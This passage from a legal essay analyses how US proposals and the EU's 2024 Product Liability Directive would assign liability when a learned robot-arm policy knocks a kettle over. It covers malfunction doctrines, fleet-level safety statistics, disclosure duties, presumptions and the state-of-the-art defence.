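The *Restatement (Third)* treats a malfunction as a departure from what the maker plainly intended the product to do. In July 2026 Geistfeld argued that this works for airbags but not for AI safety features. An airbag's maker intends it to inflate in response to particular physical triggers, so if it inflates as specified and a passenger still gets hurt, it hasn't malfunctioned. But developers of AI systems typically write their safety measures as goals, such as "do not crash". Because the developer intends the safe outcome itself, every crash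 is a malfunction, however careful the developer was and however unavoidable the crash. Geistfeld calls the resulting strict liability for anything short of perfection a "perfection tax" on the measures developers add to reduce harm.

Suppose the kettle arm's maker fits the $300,000 guard and says that its purpose is to stop the arm before it hits anything. The arms still scald three people. Each can show that the guard failed to do what the maker intended, so the maker pays them $1.2 million, for a total cost of $1.5 million. Now suppose the maker fits no guard and states no such purpose. The arms cause $3.0 million of harm, but the injured people have to prove a design defect. If they recover less than half of that amount, the maker spends less by leaving the guard off, even though the unguarded arms hurt more than twice as many people.

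The example also suggests that the tax may be smaller than Geistfeld fears. People hurt by the unguarded arm would have a good design claim, because the guard prevents losses worth six times its cost. If most of them win, the maker gains nothing by leaving the guard off. A court could also describe the guard's purpose more narrowly than "never hit anything". SimpleVLA-Guard, the safeguard that RedVLA's researchers built, halts the robot when its estimate of danger crosses a threshold. If the estimate stays too low and the robot breaks something, the guard has still done what its makers specified, much like the airbag. The outcome depends heavily on how broadly the court describes the purpose, and a maker whose advertisements promise that the arm "always stops in time" will find it hard to argue for a narrow description.

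Geistfeld proposes returning to section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, published in 1965, which made sellers strictly liable for defective products that were unreasonably dangerous. Building on research by Michael Green, he argues that the rule rested on a warranty created by tort law, although lawyers widely assume its drafters were thinking of manufacturing defects. Under this warranty, a product is defective if it malfunctions in a way that frustrates consumers' expectations. The seller can't disclaim the warranty, and the injured person doesn't need a contract with the seller. A court would ask whether the safety feature performed more dangerously than consumers expect. Consumers who have read an adequate warning about the inherent dangers don't expect perfection, so an injury alone wouldn't prove a malfunction.

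This would make testing much more useful to the kettle arm's maker. If its warning tells owners that the guard misses about four collisions in ten and to keep hot liquids out of the arm's reach, a single missed collision would be within what consumers expect. But the maker can't write that warning without knowing what the guard misses and how often. It could learn from an adversarial search that kettles are a problem, but it would need trials under ordinary conditions to get the "four in ten" figure. A vague warning such as "the arm may occasionally contact objects" shouldn't count as adequate.

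Makers might warn about dangers instead of removing them. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, points out that developers can shape what consumers expect through the information they provide. Geistfeld's word "inherent" should limit this, since a danger that a $6 guard would mostly remove is hardly inherent in robot arms. The guest making tea is a harder case, because guests don't read the manual.

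### Malfunction as evidence of negligence

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes that courts adopt a malfunction doctrine within negligence law. The proposal concerns foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. Many VLAs build on such models. If a claimant showed that the model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the jury could find the developer negligent without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it wasn't negligent.

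Not every bad result would qualify. One traditional form of *res ipsa loquitur* requires that the defendant had "exclusive control" of whatever caused the injury, but Ramakrishnan thinks control is weak evidence of whether an AI developer was careless, and suggests two other tests that courts could use separately or together. The first covers behaviour that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a person did it. The second covers behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation held by users or third parties. The sweep doesn't meet the first test, since a person who did the same thing would be clumsy rather than criminal. It fits the second well, which also covers the guest as a third party.

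Ramakrishnan justifies the inference by arguing that a clear malfunction usually means the developer either failed to take a precaution that would have detected a serious risk, or knew about the risk and released the model anyway. Adversarial testing is relevant to both. A maker that never searched for the sweep would struggle to rebut the charge that it failed to detect it. A maker that found the sweep and shipped the arm unchanged is in a worse position, because Ramakrishnan thinks such knowledge might justify punitive damages. A maker has a real defence if it ran a competent search, with hot and breakable objects on its list, and either found nothing or fitted a guard that worked in later tests. The jury could still find it negligent, but would have some evidence of care to weigh.

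One objection is that claimants who don't have to prove fault have less reason to search the company's files, and lawsuits are one way the public learns what companies skipped. Ramakrishnan replies that it is wrong to make an injured person bear extra costs for everyone else's benefit, and that claimants will search anyway because worse conduct tends to bring larger awards. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, the family alleges that the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. People suing robot makers would probably make similar allegations about missing tests even if the law didn't require them to.

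The doctrine would also help people who can't find an expert. Ramakrishnan notes that many independent testers used to work at the large AI companies, may still own shares in them, and depend on them for model access. Robotics may be less concentrated, but few experts can tell a jury what a competent search of a VLA would have found.

### Training data as a manufacturing defect

Herbosch proposes treating inadequate training as a manufacturing defect, which would be much harder on makers. A maker is liable for a manufacturing defect even if it took all possible care, and Casey regards this as the only truly strict part of modern product liability. If a court defines the product narrowly, as the trained network's parameters and the operations it performs, then training data looks like a component or a step in production, and flawed data could count as a manufacturing defect. Herbosch would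 extend this to inadequate training in general, but acknowledges that no established case law supports it.

In the kettle example, every demonstration was accurate and the data's only fault was what it left out, so "inadequate training" fits better than "flawed data". But the claimant still has to show that the arm departed from its intended design. If the maker's specification required cluttered counters and the recording crew tidied them to save time, the departure is as clear as a missing bolt. If the specification never mentioned clutter, the data matched it. A maker that wrote careful specifications would therefore face more liability than one that wrote none, which resembles Geistfeld's perfection tax.

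Ramakrishnan thinks an AI model's malfunctions probably don't fit this category, because every unit shares the flaw. A shared flaw doesn't entirely settle the question, since a contaminated batch of flour can spoil every loaf in a shop, but a court would have to read the category very broadly to include an AI model's malfunctions.

Prior testing would be no defence under Herbosch's rule, because care is irrelevant to a manufacturing defect. Testing would help the maker only by preventing the injury. If a search had found the sweep, the claimant could use it as evidence that the training was inadequate.

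### One driver for the whole fleet

Marchant (2012) asked how much weight a judge or jury would give to the overall safety of self-driving cars when deciding who was liable for a particular crash. Geistfeld (2017) answered that if the system was fully functioning, courts should judge its driving by the data for the whole fleet, regardless of the circumstances of the crash. He reasoned that a single operating system in effect drives the entire fleet, whereas human drivers each have their own habits. Under his proposal, the maker would have met its duty to design the system reasonably safely if testing before sale sufficiently showed that the fleet was at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles.

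The maker would still have to warn buyers about the remaining risk. Geistfeld proposed that it do this by disclosing the annual insurance premium, which insurers could calculate from the same data. The maker would also remain liable for faulty hardware, programming errors, hacking, unsafe deployment and designs that favoured its customers over bystanders.

The same reasoning applies to 50,000 arms with identical weights. Since the sweep is a learned failure, it would count as normal operation, and the fleet's average would include it. The expected harm is $20 per robot-year, or $8 with the guard. An insurer would add its own costs, and buyers could compare the resulting premium with a rival robot's. But buyers wouldn't learn from "$20 a year" that they should move the kettle.

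The proposal would give makers a definite target and stop a jury from condemning a robot that prevents far more injuries than it causes. But it is unclear whether meeting the target should excuse a maker from fixing a particular danger that it could have found.

### What a good average can hide

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, agree that self-driving cars should cause less harm than human drivers, but they don't think this is enough. They imagine cars that cut pedestrian deaths by 90%, but where every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. They note that saving 1,000 lives doesn't excuse a homicide, and that courts don't let people offset a careless act with a good record.

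One proposal would hold a computer driver to the same standard of negligence as a human driver, with the manufacturer responsible. By that standard, a safe record is no defence for the maker of a robot arm that knocks a full kettle off the counter to reach a cup. A person who did the same would be careless, however many cups they had fetched safely before.

Total harm can also fall while harm to people who are already vulnerable rises. Koopman and Widen quote another researcher's example of an automated car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. The public may reject that car even though it saves 900 lives overall. Similarly, a kitchen robot might spare its owner many minor burns but scald more toddlers, because the water would land at about their height. Geistfeld's exception for bystanders would cover visitors, but perhaps not the owner's own children.

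A fleet's average safety record can also look good because a safety feature offsets a dangerous computer driver. Koopman and Widen describe a hypothetical fleet that is 10% safer than human-driven cars only because all its cars have automatic emergency braking. The computer driver is more dangerous than a person would be in the same car, but the automatic braking more than compensates. They call this a risk subsidy. One analysis offers some evidence of a similar effect in real cars. It estimated that early adopters of an automation feature had an 11% higher crash rate with it on than with it off.

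The kettle arm's guard could hide a worse policy in the same way. With the guard fitted, the fleet injures three people. If the maker then ships a faster policy that sweeps 2.5 times as often, injuries return to 7.5, so the fleet's record looks the same as it did before the guard, even though the policy is now more dangerous. A search that runs each policy with the guard switched off would reveal the worse policy before anyone got hurt.

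### How long a clean record has to be

Geistfeld's 2017 proposal requires data from before the robots go on sale, which is a problem when injuries are rare. If injuries again occur independently and at a constant rate, here called *r* per robot-year, the chance of none in *N* robot-years is e^(−*rN*). To reject a given rate with 95% confidence, a clean record has to be so long that it would have had no more than a 5% chance of occurring at that rate:

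e^(−*rN*) = 0.05, so *rN* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *r* ≈ 3/*N*

After *N* robot-years without an injury, the maker can say with 95% confidence that the injury rate is below about 3/*N* per robot-year. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The last column below shows how long a trial with 200 arms would take.

| Robot-years without an injury | The injury rate is below | Time needed with 200 arms |
|---|---|---|
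| 100 | 1 per 33 robot-years | 6 months |
| 60,000 | 1 per 20,000 robot-years | 300 years |
| 120,000 | 1 per 40,000 robot-years | 600 years |

The six-month trial in volunteers' homes is almost useless for this purpose. Even if nobody gets hurt, the true injury rate could still be high enough to harm about 4,500 people over the life of the fleet. To show that the robot meets a safety target of one injury per 20,000 robot-years, the maker needs 60,000 robot-years without an injury. If one per 20,000 is instead the conventional baseline and the robot has to be twice as safe, the maker needs 120,000, which is four fifths of the fleet's total use over three years.

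After a single injury, the maker would need about 95,000 robot-years to demonstrate a rate below one in 20,000. Good robots would also often fail this test. An arm with a true injury rate of one per 40,000 robot-years is twice as safe as the target requires, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 60,000 robot-years without an injury.

Kalra and Paddock reached a similar conclusion about cars in *Driving to Safety*. They calculated that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. This would have taken the test fleets of the time tens or even hundreds of years, so test-driving alone couldn't demonstrate that reliability before sale.

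After the sale, a fleet of 50,000 arms reaches 60,000 robot-years in about 14 months, but at one injury per 20,000 robot-years it will have scalded about three people by then. The old safety record may not apply once the network is retrained. Koopman and Widen note this problem with mileage that spans several software versions. They also warn that one bad update could cause a cluster of severe crashes across a fleet, which would break the assumption that injuries occur independently.

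A maker can shorten the trial by counting something more common than injuries. In the kettle example, one sweep in 20 scalds somebody, so the arms sweep about once per 1,000 robot-years. Showing that sweeps are rarer than that takes only 3,000 robot-years without a sweep, or 6,000 arms running for six months. This is still a large trial, and counting sweeps helps only if the ratio of sweeps to scalds stays the same from home to home. Koopman and Widen are similarly unsure how well minor car crashes predict deaths.

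### Where adversarial findings matter most

Adversarial findings would matter little under Geistfeld's 2017 rule. A search might show that the arm hits a kettle 90% of the time when one is in the way, but this barely affects the average if kettles are rarely in the way. The maker could know about the sweep, not fix it and still meet the target. That seems wrong when the fix costs $6 per robot. The findings would also do little to help the maker's defence under section 3 or Herbosch's proposal, because neither depends on how careful the maker was.

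Adversarial findings could be decisive under Ramakrishnan's proposal, especially if the maker has to prove that it wasn't negligent, because it would then need to show what it searched for, found and changed. They also fit Koopman and Widen's concern about patterns of harm that a better design could avoid at reasonable cost, since adversarial testing is meant to find such patterns.

Fleet data are more useful as evidence of how often a danger arises (the probability in Hand's formula) than as a defence against every claim about a particular danger. A maker with 100,000 robot-years of records can show that kettles seldom get in the way, but it should still have to explain why it didn't fix the sweep.

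### A baseline for the kitchen

A claim that a robot is "twice as safe" needs a baseline. Even for cars, whose crashes police and insurers have counted for decades, the comparison is difficult. Koopman and Widen say it has to account for road type, weather, the vehicle's age and equipment, and who the drivers and victims are. In Pennsylvania, road type alone changes the death rate per mile by a factor of about five.

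Kitchens vary just as much, and nobody counts how often people reach for cups, so although hospitals may record scalds, we can't calculate a rate per reach. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a general-purpose assistant that runs a smart home and burns it down. There is no comparable class of human workers whose fire record could serve as a standard. Comparing the assistant with other AI systems doesn't help much, because it isn't clear whether to include systems with a different architecture, computing power or job. Other robots' safety record would also be a poor standard if every robot on the market swept kettles off counters.

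Measuring risk per year instead of per cup can reverse the result. Suppose a person fetching a cup scalds somebody once in a million tries, a figure invented like the arm's rate of once in 2 million. The arm is then twice as safe per cup, which just meets Geistfeld's target. But if a household that used to fetch 100 cups a year by hand now asks the arm for 250, its yearly risk of a scald rises by a quarter. For an owner who can't easily walk to the kitchen, those extra cups may be the main reason to have the robot, and a fair comparison has to count that benefit.

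A better baseline for a household robot is a person in the same scene. The maker can take the scenes in which its search made the arm misbehave, set them up with a kettle of cold water, and ask 50 volunteers to fetch the cup. If none of them knocks the kettle over, the human rate is below about 6% by the rule of three, compared with 90% for the arm. The test takes an afternoon, needs no accident statistics, and would give a jury a concrete reason to call the arm's sweep a malfunction.

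## When a robot is defective in European law

Courts in the European Union will face much the same question about what a robot arm should do near a kettle. Professional judges usually decide such cases there, and they start from a statute. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), or the 2024 Directive, covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law and, with few exceptions, may not make it stricter or more lenient.

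Liability under the Directive does not depend on fault. According to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*, a summary of how the law came about, the injured person must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Even the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect depends on the state of knowledge, not on the maker's care. So the Directive does not require adversarial testing before release, and doing it does not excuse the maker from liability, though the results can be important evidence about the robot arm.

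### The safety people may expect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect", or the safety that EU or national law requires. The first part resembles California's consumer expectations test, but what people are entitled to expect can differ from what they actually expect. According to the recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles, a court should objectively assess what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what the injured person expected. Buyers who hope that a robot will never break anything are not necessarily entitled to expect that. A judge could also find that people were entitled to expect better robots even if everybody had become resigned to clumsy ones.

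The court has to consider all the circumstances. Article 7 lists nine, and how thoroughly the maker tested is not among them.

Foreseeable use is the easiest point for the person scalded by the kettle to prove, because people keep kettles on kitchen counters and will ask the arm for a cup while a kettle is there. Foreseeable use also includes some misuse, such as lapses of concentration and the behaviour of children. The maker can't avoid liability by printing "keep hot liquids out of the arm's reach" in the manual, because under recital 31 a warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe. Geistfeld's proposal for American law, in which an adequate warning lowers what consumers expect, would be much more favourable to makers.

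The court must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after the sale. Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024) points out that makers may be liable if such products develop unexpectedly harmful behaviour. The kettle arm's weights don't change in the customer's home, so this factor doesn't strictly apply to it, but the reason behind the factor does. EU legislators thought people could legitimately expect a product's software and algorithms to prevent hazardous behaviour. It would be odd if a maker were liable for a sweep its robot learned in the kitchen but not for one it learned in the factory.

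Home robots also depend on other products and services. A voice assistant that passes on the owner's instructions can count as a component of the robot if the maker supplied it or agreed to its use. Other digital services that the robot needs to work can count too. An internet connection doesn't count, but a robot that becomes dangerous when the connection drops, for example by letting go of a pan of hot oil, may be defective. A remote operator is as hard to classify as in American law, because the Directive doesn't cover services as such.

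The company that supplied the learned policy can be liable alongside the robot maker, as the maker of a defective component. If the policy was free, open-source software released outside any commercial activity, the European Union's legislators intended the robot maker, not the software's developers, to be liable for its defects. This could affect a small company that builds its robot on a freely available VLA.

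Timing matters more than it does in most American claims. A product is normally judged by the safety expectations at the time it reached the market, but if the maker keeps control of it after that, the relevant time is when control ends. Under Article 4, being able to supply software updates counts as control. Suppose the maker sells a robot arm in January 2027 and can still update it when it scalds somebody in 2029. The court would presumably apply the expectations of 2029, so an arm that was safe enough when sold could later become defective. But a better robot or a better update doesn't by itself make the older version defective. The claimant would have to show that people in 2029 are entitled to expect an arm to avoid kettles, not merely that newer arms avoid them.

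Judges must also consider relevant safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity, and recalls, though under recital 34 a recall does not itself create a presumption that the product was defective. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, as a smoke alarm's is, its failure to do so counts towards a finding that it was defective. This resembles Geistfeld's "perfection tax" on safety features but is milder, because the failure is one circumstance among several. The rule would also apply more naturally to a guard that another company sells as an add-on than to an arm with a guard built in, since the arm's purpose is to fetch things.

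### Airbags and industry custom

The 1985 Directive defined a defect in similar terms, so judgments under it are still a good guide. The most useful one for robot makers is the airbag judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice of 16 June 2009. A driver ran over potholes at the edge of a road, and the car's side airbags went off without a collision. He said this had injured an artery in his neck and caused a stroke. The lower courts dismissed his claim, but the Federal Court sent it back for another hearing.

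The court held that a maker has to take the design measures that the latest science and technology make possible when the product reaches the market, provided they are suitable for preventing the harm and reasonable to demand. Industry custom doesn't determine which measures are required, because an industry's precautions can lag behind what is technically possible, as Hand had said about tugs. Whether a measure is reasonable depends on how serious the danger is, what the measure costs and how it affects the product's usefulness. If no reasonable measure would remove the danger, the maker has to consider whether it may sell the product at all, and if it does sell it, it has to warn people of the danger.

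This is close to the American risk-utility test, so the kettle arm does badly without its guard, and showing that no competitor fitted one wouldn't help the maker. The maker's main argument would again be that the guard interrupts too many harmless jobs to be a reasonable requirement. Trials with the guard fitted could show whether that is true.

Someone suing under section 2(b) must propose an alternative design in every case. A German claimant doesn't always have to, but if they argue that a safer arm was possible, the court will want to know how it would have been designed.

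### Hips and the English comparison

English courts apply the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the 1985 Directive and which the 2024 Directive does not replace. In *Gee v. DePuy* (2018), patients with metal-on-metal artificial hips said debris from the joints had damaged the surrounding tissue. They argued that the hips' tendency to cause this reaction was itself the defect.

Mrs Justice Andrews, in the High Court, disagreed. All artificial hips shed debris as they wear, and any of them may eventually fail. The patients therefore had to show that these hips carried a materially greater risk than people were entitled to expect, judged against the other hips available when these came on the market. They couldn't show this from the statistics, and their claims failed. She held that the court could weigh a product's benefits and, in a suitable case, whether the maker could have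 avoided the risk. She also held that the level of safety people are entitled to expect is fixed when the product reaches the market, but that the court can use everything learned before the trial to judge how safe it actually was.

That last point helps a person injured by a robot, because an expert can use a search program published in 2028 to show how a robot arm sold in 2026 behaves, without having to argue that the maker should have used it.

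The need for a comparison is less helpful to claimants, because the maker will say that every robot arm knocks something over now and then. Suppose rival arms scald one person per 40,000 robot-years, half the kettle arm's rate. Over three years, a rival fleet of 50,000 would then scald 3.75 people on average, against 7.5 for the kettle arm. If the kettle arm has scalded seven people by then, that is fairly good evidence, since a fleet with the rival's rate would have only about a 9% chance of scalding at least that many. But after the first year, the expected numbers are only 2.5 for the kettle arm and 1.25 for the rival. A fleet with the rival's rate would scald two or more people in that year about 36% of the time, so the first people to sue would have very little evidence.

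Simulation allows a quicker comparison. An expert could put both arms through the same 200 kettle scenes. Suppose this arm sweeps in 60% of them and the rival in 6%. Nobody knows how often a kettle is in the way, but if both arms do similar jobs in similar kitchens, that number is about the same for both and cancels out. This arm is then roughly ten times as likely as the rival to cause a spill. The comparison is fair only if the scenes resemble real counters and don't come from a search that looked only for this arm's weaknesses, since almost any rival would look good in scenes chosen that way.

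### Does one bad arm make 50,000 defective?

In 2005 a manufacturer told doctors that a seal in some of its pacemakers could gradually degrade and drain the battery early. It also reported a switch fault in some of its implantable defibrillators. Surgeons replaced devices in several German patients, and nobody established that the removed devices had been faulty. The patients' health insurers sued for their costs.

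In *Boston Scientific* (2015), a case about pacemakers and implantable defibrillators, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that if products in the same group or production series have a potential defect, a court may treat any one of them as defective without proof that it has the fault. The Court of Justice stressed how vulnerable patients with these devices are and how much harm a failure could do. It also held that surgery to replace a defective device counts as personal injury if the operation is necessary to overcome the defect.

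Suppose a university laboratory takes one kettle arm, runs an adversarial search and finds the sweep. A claimant would argue that every arm running that policy is defective. This argument looks even stronger than it did for the pacemakers, because every arm has identical weights, while only some of the pacemakers had bad seals. EU legislators also wrote a version of the *Boston Scientific* rule into recital 30, so that a court can find a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective.

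The maker has two good replies. First, Recital 30 introduces the rule as a response to the especially high expectations people have of products such as life-sustaining medical devices, and a cup-fetching arm is not that kind of product. Second, and more importantly, the laboratory hasn't proven that any arm is defective, only that an arm sweeps when someone puts a kettle in a certain place. A tendency to do harm is not a defect, under the reasoning in *Gee*, until somebody shows that it exceeds what people may expect. In the kettle example, about one arm in 6,700 scalds anyone during its three years of use.

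It seems best to separate the finding about an arm's behaviour from the legal verdict on it. The finding applies to every arm with the same weights, cameras and guard, because they will all tend to do the same thing in the same scene. The laboratory's result doesn't settle whether that behaviour makes an arm defective. But once a court has decided that the sweep falls below the safety people may expect, it would be strange to make the next claimant prove that again for an identical arm. The relevant series is then defined by software version rather than factory batch, so an update that removes the sweep takes an arm out of the series.

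The owners of the other arms wouldn't receive any money, because Article 6 covers injury, damage to other property and loss of private data, but not damage to the defective product itself. Replacing a kitchen arm causes no injury, unlike replacing a pacemaker, which requires surgery. The finding would matter mainly to anyone else scalded by one of the arms.

### Making the maker hand over its files

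American litigants can routinely demand each other's documents, while litigants in German civil cases have much less access. Article 9 reduces this difference. A claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may see them.

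In the kettle arm case, the claimant might show that the claim is plausible with the hospital record, a photograph of the counter and a published study in which similar policies knock things over. The claimant could then ask for the arm's log of the accident, the maker's test reports and the weights the arm was running. The European Union's legislators also intended disclosure to cover documents that the maker has to create by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. A court might therefore order a list of every test run in which the arm hit something other than its target. It probably couldn't use Article 9 to make the maker run a new search, because the maker wouldn't yet have the results at its disposal. The claimant's expert could run that search with the disclosed weights.

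The DIHK, Germany's national chamber of commerce and industry, objects to these rules in its *Stellungnahme Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). It argues that they contradict fundamental principles of civil procedure and that companies will have to prepare elaborate documentation to protect themselves against fishing expeditions.

### The presumptions in Article 10

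The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But Article 10 requires courts to presume some of these in certain circumstances, and the maker can try to rebut each presumption.

#### Refusal to disclose

If a court orders the maker to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 and the maker fails to do so, the court must presume that the arm was defective. A maker therefore gains little by withholding a damaging test report. The presumption can harm its case more than the report, which might show only that the arm swept in two scenes out of 500. To rebut the presumption, the maker would need good evidence that the arm was safe, and would usually have to produce the records it had withheld.

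Deleted weights are a harder problem because a maker that overwrote them before anyone complained can say they are no longer at its disposal. The Directive leaves other penalties for non-disclosure to national law, so the consequences may differ between countries.

#### Breach of a mandatory safety requirement

The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the arm broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of damage that occurred. A rule about unexpected contact with people or objects might count if the arm scalded someone, but a rule about radio interference wouldn't. Under recital 46, a product breaches such a requirement if it lacks the legally required means of logging its operation.

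A test result helps the injured person here if it shows that the arm exceeded a legal limit. A result can help the maker if it shows that the arm met the limit or that the breach did not affect the arm's safety. The absence of an adversarial test triggers this presumption only if a safety law requires such a test.

#### Obvious malfunction

The third presumption applies if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances. It resembles the American malfunction doctrine. The legislators give the example of an exploding glass bottle. They thought it unnecessarily burdensome to require proof of a defect when the circumstances make it indisputable.

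A robot maker will certainly dispute the sweep, again arguing that the arm did what it had learned to do. If that were enough, no learned failure could be an obvious malfunction, and that can't be right when a machine tips boiling water over a guest. If the arm's log rules out a last-moment shove, most judges would probably call the malfunction obvious, and the test with 50 volunteers would also help. A subtler failure, such as pressing slightly too hard on a cabinet door until the hinge gives way weeks later, wouldn't count as an obvious malfunction.

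The maker's best rebuttal would be to rerun the recorded scene on the weights it shipped. If the arm goes round the kettle in all of 1,000 runs, its sweep rate in that scene is below about 0.3% by the rule of three, and somebody probably pushed the kettle at the last moment. This assumes that the simulator reproduces the scene faithfully. A pre-release search that found no failures is much weaker evidence, because the judge already knows that the kettle ended up on the floor, and the search might never have tried this arrangement.

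#### Excessive difficulty

The last route is for claimants who have received the maker's files and still can't prove their case. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving them, particularly because of technical complexity, and shows that the defect or the link is likely. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a source of complexity, and the claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes proof hard. "Likely" is meant to be a lower standard than the usual one in countries that demand a high degree of probability, such as Germany, where judges ordinarily have to be convinced that a fact is true.

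Published adversarial results could be enough to show that a defect is likely. If researchers found the sweep in four policies built on the same base model, this arm probably has it too. A claimant who has the actual weights, and whose expert finds the sweep in 45 of 50 searches, may struggle to argue that proving the defect is excessively difficult. But that claimant hardly needs the presumption, because those results are strong direct evidence of the defect. The presumption is most useful where the weights are missing or a fair rerun would cost more than the claim is worth.

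#### The causal link

Once the court finds the arm defective, it must presume causation if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect, as scalds are with an arm that sweeps kettles off counters. The European Union's legislators expected judges to rely mainly on similar cases. The first claimant won't have any, but test results that show toppled containers might partly substitute for them.

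If the defect is the sweep itself, the claimant doesn't have to show that a guard would have stopped that particular sweep. Under Article 13, a third party's contribution doesn't reduce the maker's liability, although the injured person's own fault can. The maker therefore can't reduce what it owes a guest by blaming the owner who left the kettle there. Likewise, if a defect in the arm's security let a hacker take it over, the maker can't reduce its liability by blaming the hacker.

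### Old arms and new arms

The 1985 Directive continues to apply to products that reached the market before 9 December 2026. The original text of the new Directive covered only products that reached the market after that date, so neither would have covered a robot arm first sold on 9 December. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected this by changing the date in the new Directive to 8 December.

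Which law applies depends on when someone first supplied the product on the EU market in the course of business. EU product law normally applies this test to each individual item, not to the product model. If the maker delivers one kettle arm to a shop on 1 December and another on 15 December, the first falls under the old law even if nobody buys it until February. Both arms have the same weights and may sweep. A claimant harmed by either arm can argue that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, but only a claimant harmed by the second can use the new disclosure rights and presumptions.

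Under recital 40, however, a software update that substantially modifies a product counts as a new supply at the time of the update. A small correction wouldn't be enough. But if in 2027 the maker sends its older arms a network that lets them cook, and this creates hazards that its first risk assessment never considered, the owners could argue that the arms are now new products under the new law.

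Germany has finished its implementing law in time. The government's bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), had its first reading on 4 March, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026), and replaces an Act from 1989. Parliament passed it on 8 October and the official gazette published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). It takes effect on 9 December. In *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), Nicolas expects that only the first court decisions will show when a software fault leads to compensation.

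Austria is behind in turning the Directive into national law. Its justice ministry's draft reached parliament on 23 October and consultation closed on 12 November, but the government had not introduced a bill by 4 December, according to Januschewsky. The delay could hurt claimants, because a directive doesn't ordinarily bind private companies until a state has made it national law. Until then, an Austrian court would have to read the existing Act in line with the Directive as far as the Act's wording allows, and it is doubtful that this could produce a whole set of new presumptions. The Austrian draft would apply to products marketed after 8 December, so even if parliament passes it late, it may still cover products marketed in the meantime.

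### Carelessness under national law

The 2024 Directive leaves claims based on fault to each country's own law. Only natural persons can recover under the Directive, and not for property they use exclusively for work. A café whose espresso machine the arm knocks over therefore has to bring a fault claim or rely on its contract.

The European Commission also wanted to harmonise part of this area. Its proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, a presumption that the defendant's fault caused what the AI system did. In the proposal's recitals, reproduced by EU Monitor, the Commission warned that without EU action some member states would probably adapt their own rules and fragment the market. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, according to Chambers and Partners'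 *The EU's approach to AI liability*.

A claimant who says that the maker carelessly failed to test therefore has to use national law. Such a claim is easier to make in Germany than it sounds. Since a 1968 case about a contaminated poultry vaccine, German courts have generally required a maker whose defective product injured someone to prove that it was not at fault, which would be difficult for a maker that never searched for dangerous behaviour. German makers must also keep monitoring their products after the sale, so a company that released its robot arm before anyone had published a suitable search could still be at fault if it ignored the results when they appeared.

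## The European state-of-the-art defence

A maker that kept up with the research and still missed the sweep will want to argue that nobody could have found it. The 2024 Directive allows this argument, which lawyers call the state-of-the-art defence or the development risk defence. The defence matters only once a court has found the robot arm defective. If it succeeds, the scalded person recovers nothing under the Directive, however dangerous the arm was.

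### What the maker has to prove

Under Article 11(1)(e) of the European Union's Directive, the maker, not the injured person, has to prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. If the maker has overwritten the old weights and nobody can tell what a search would have found, the defence fails. In *Valentine*, the California implant case, the same kind of uncertainty counted against the patient.

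"Objective" means that the court considers the most advanced knowledge that was accessible (recital 52), not what this particular maker knew. If the maker's own knowledge were the test, the maker that read the least would have the best defence, and a claim that is supposed to be independent of fault would become a dispute about how diligently the engineers followed the literature.

Article 11 does not mention the cost of discovery, so the start-up that could reasonably decline a $500,000 test under Hand's formula still can't use the European defence if that test would have revealed the sweep. But there has to be some practical limit on what counts as discoverable, because a maker could find almost any danger with 60,000 robot-years of trials. A sensible court would ask whether an expert using the methods available at the time had a realistic chance of finding the danger, whether or not the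 search was worth the money.

The 1985 Directive contained an earlier version of the defence, which still governs older products.

| | 1985 Directive | 2024 Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Whose knowledge counts | Not stated, but courts read it as objective | Expressly objective |
| Relevant time | When the maker put the product into circulation | When the product reached the market, or while it stayed within the maker's control |
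| Exclusion by member states | Allowed for any product | Old exclusions may stay, new ones only for specific categories |

For robots, the most important change is to the relevant time. A maker that can still send software updates still controls the arm, so research published years after the sale can defeat the defence. But under Article 17, the right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, unless the injured person has already sued.

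Article 11 is ambiguous because it puts "or" between the moment of sale and the period of control, which a maker could read as a choice. The maker would then always choose the day of sale, when knowledge was at its lowest, and the extension would have no effect. That can't be what the legislators wanted. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, which suggests that the defect must have stayed undiscoverable throughout that period.

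Article 11 doesn't mention the date of the accident either. Suppose the arm scalds someone in March 2028, and in June, while the maker can still update the arm, a university publishes the first method that could have found the danger. Under a literal reading of Article 11, the June paper defeats the defence for the March accident, although it was published too late to prevent it. A court would probably consider only what was known by the time of the accident.

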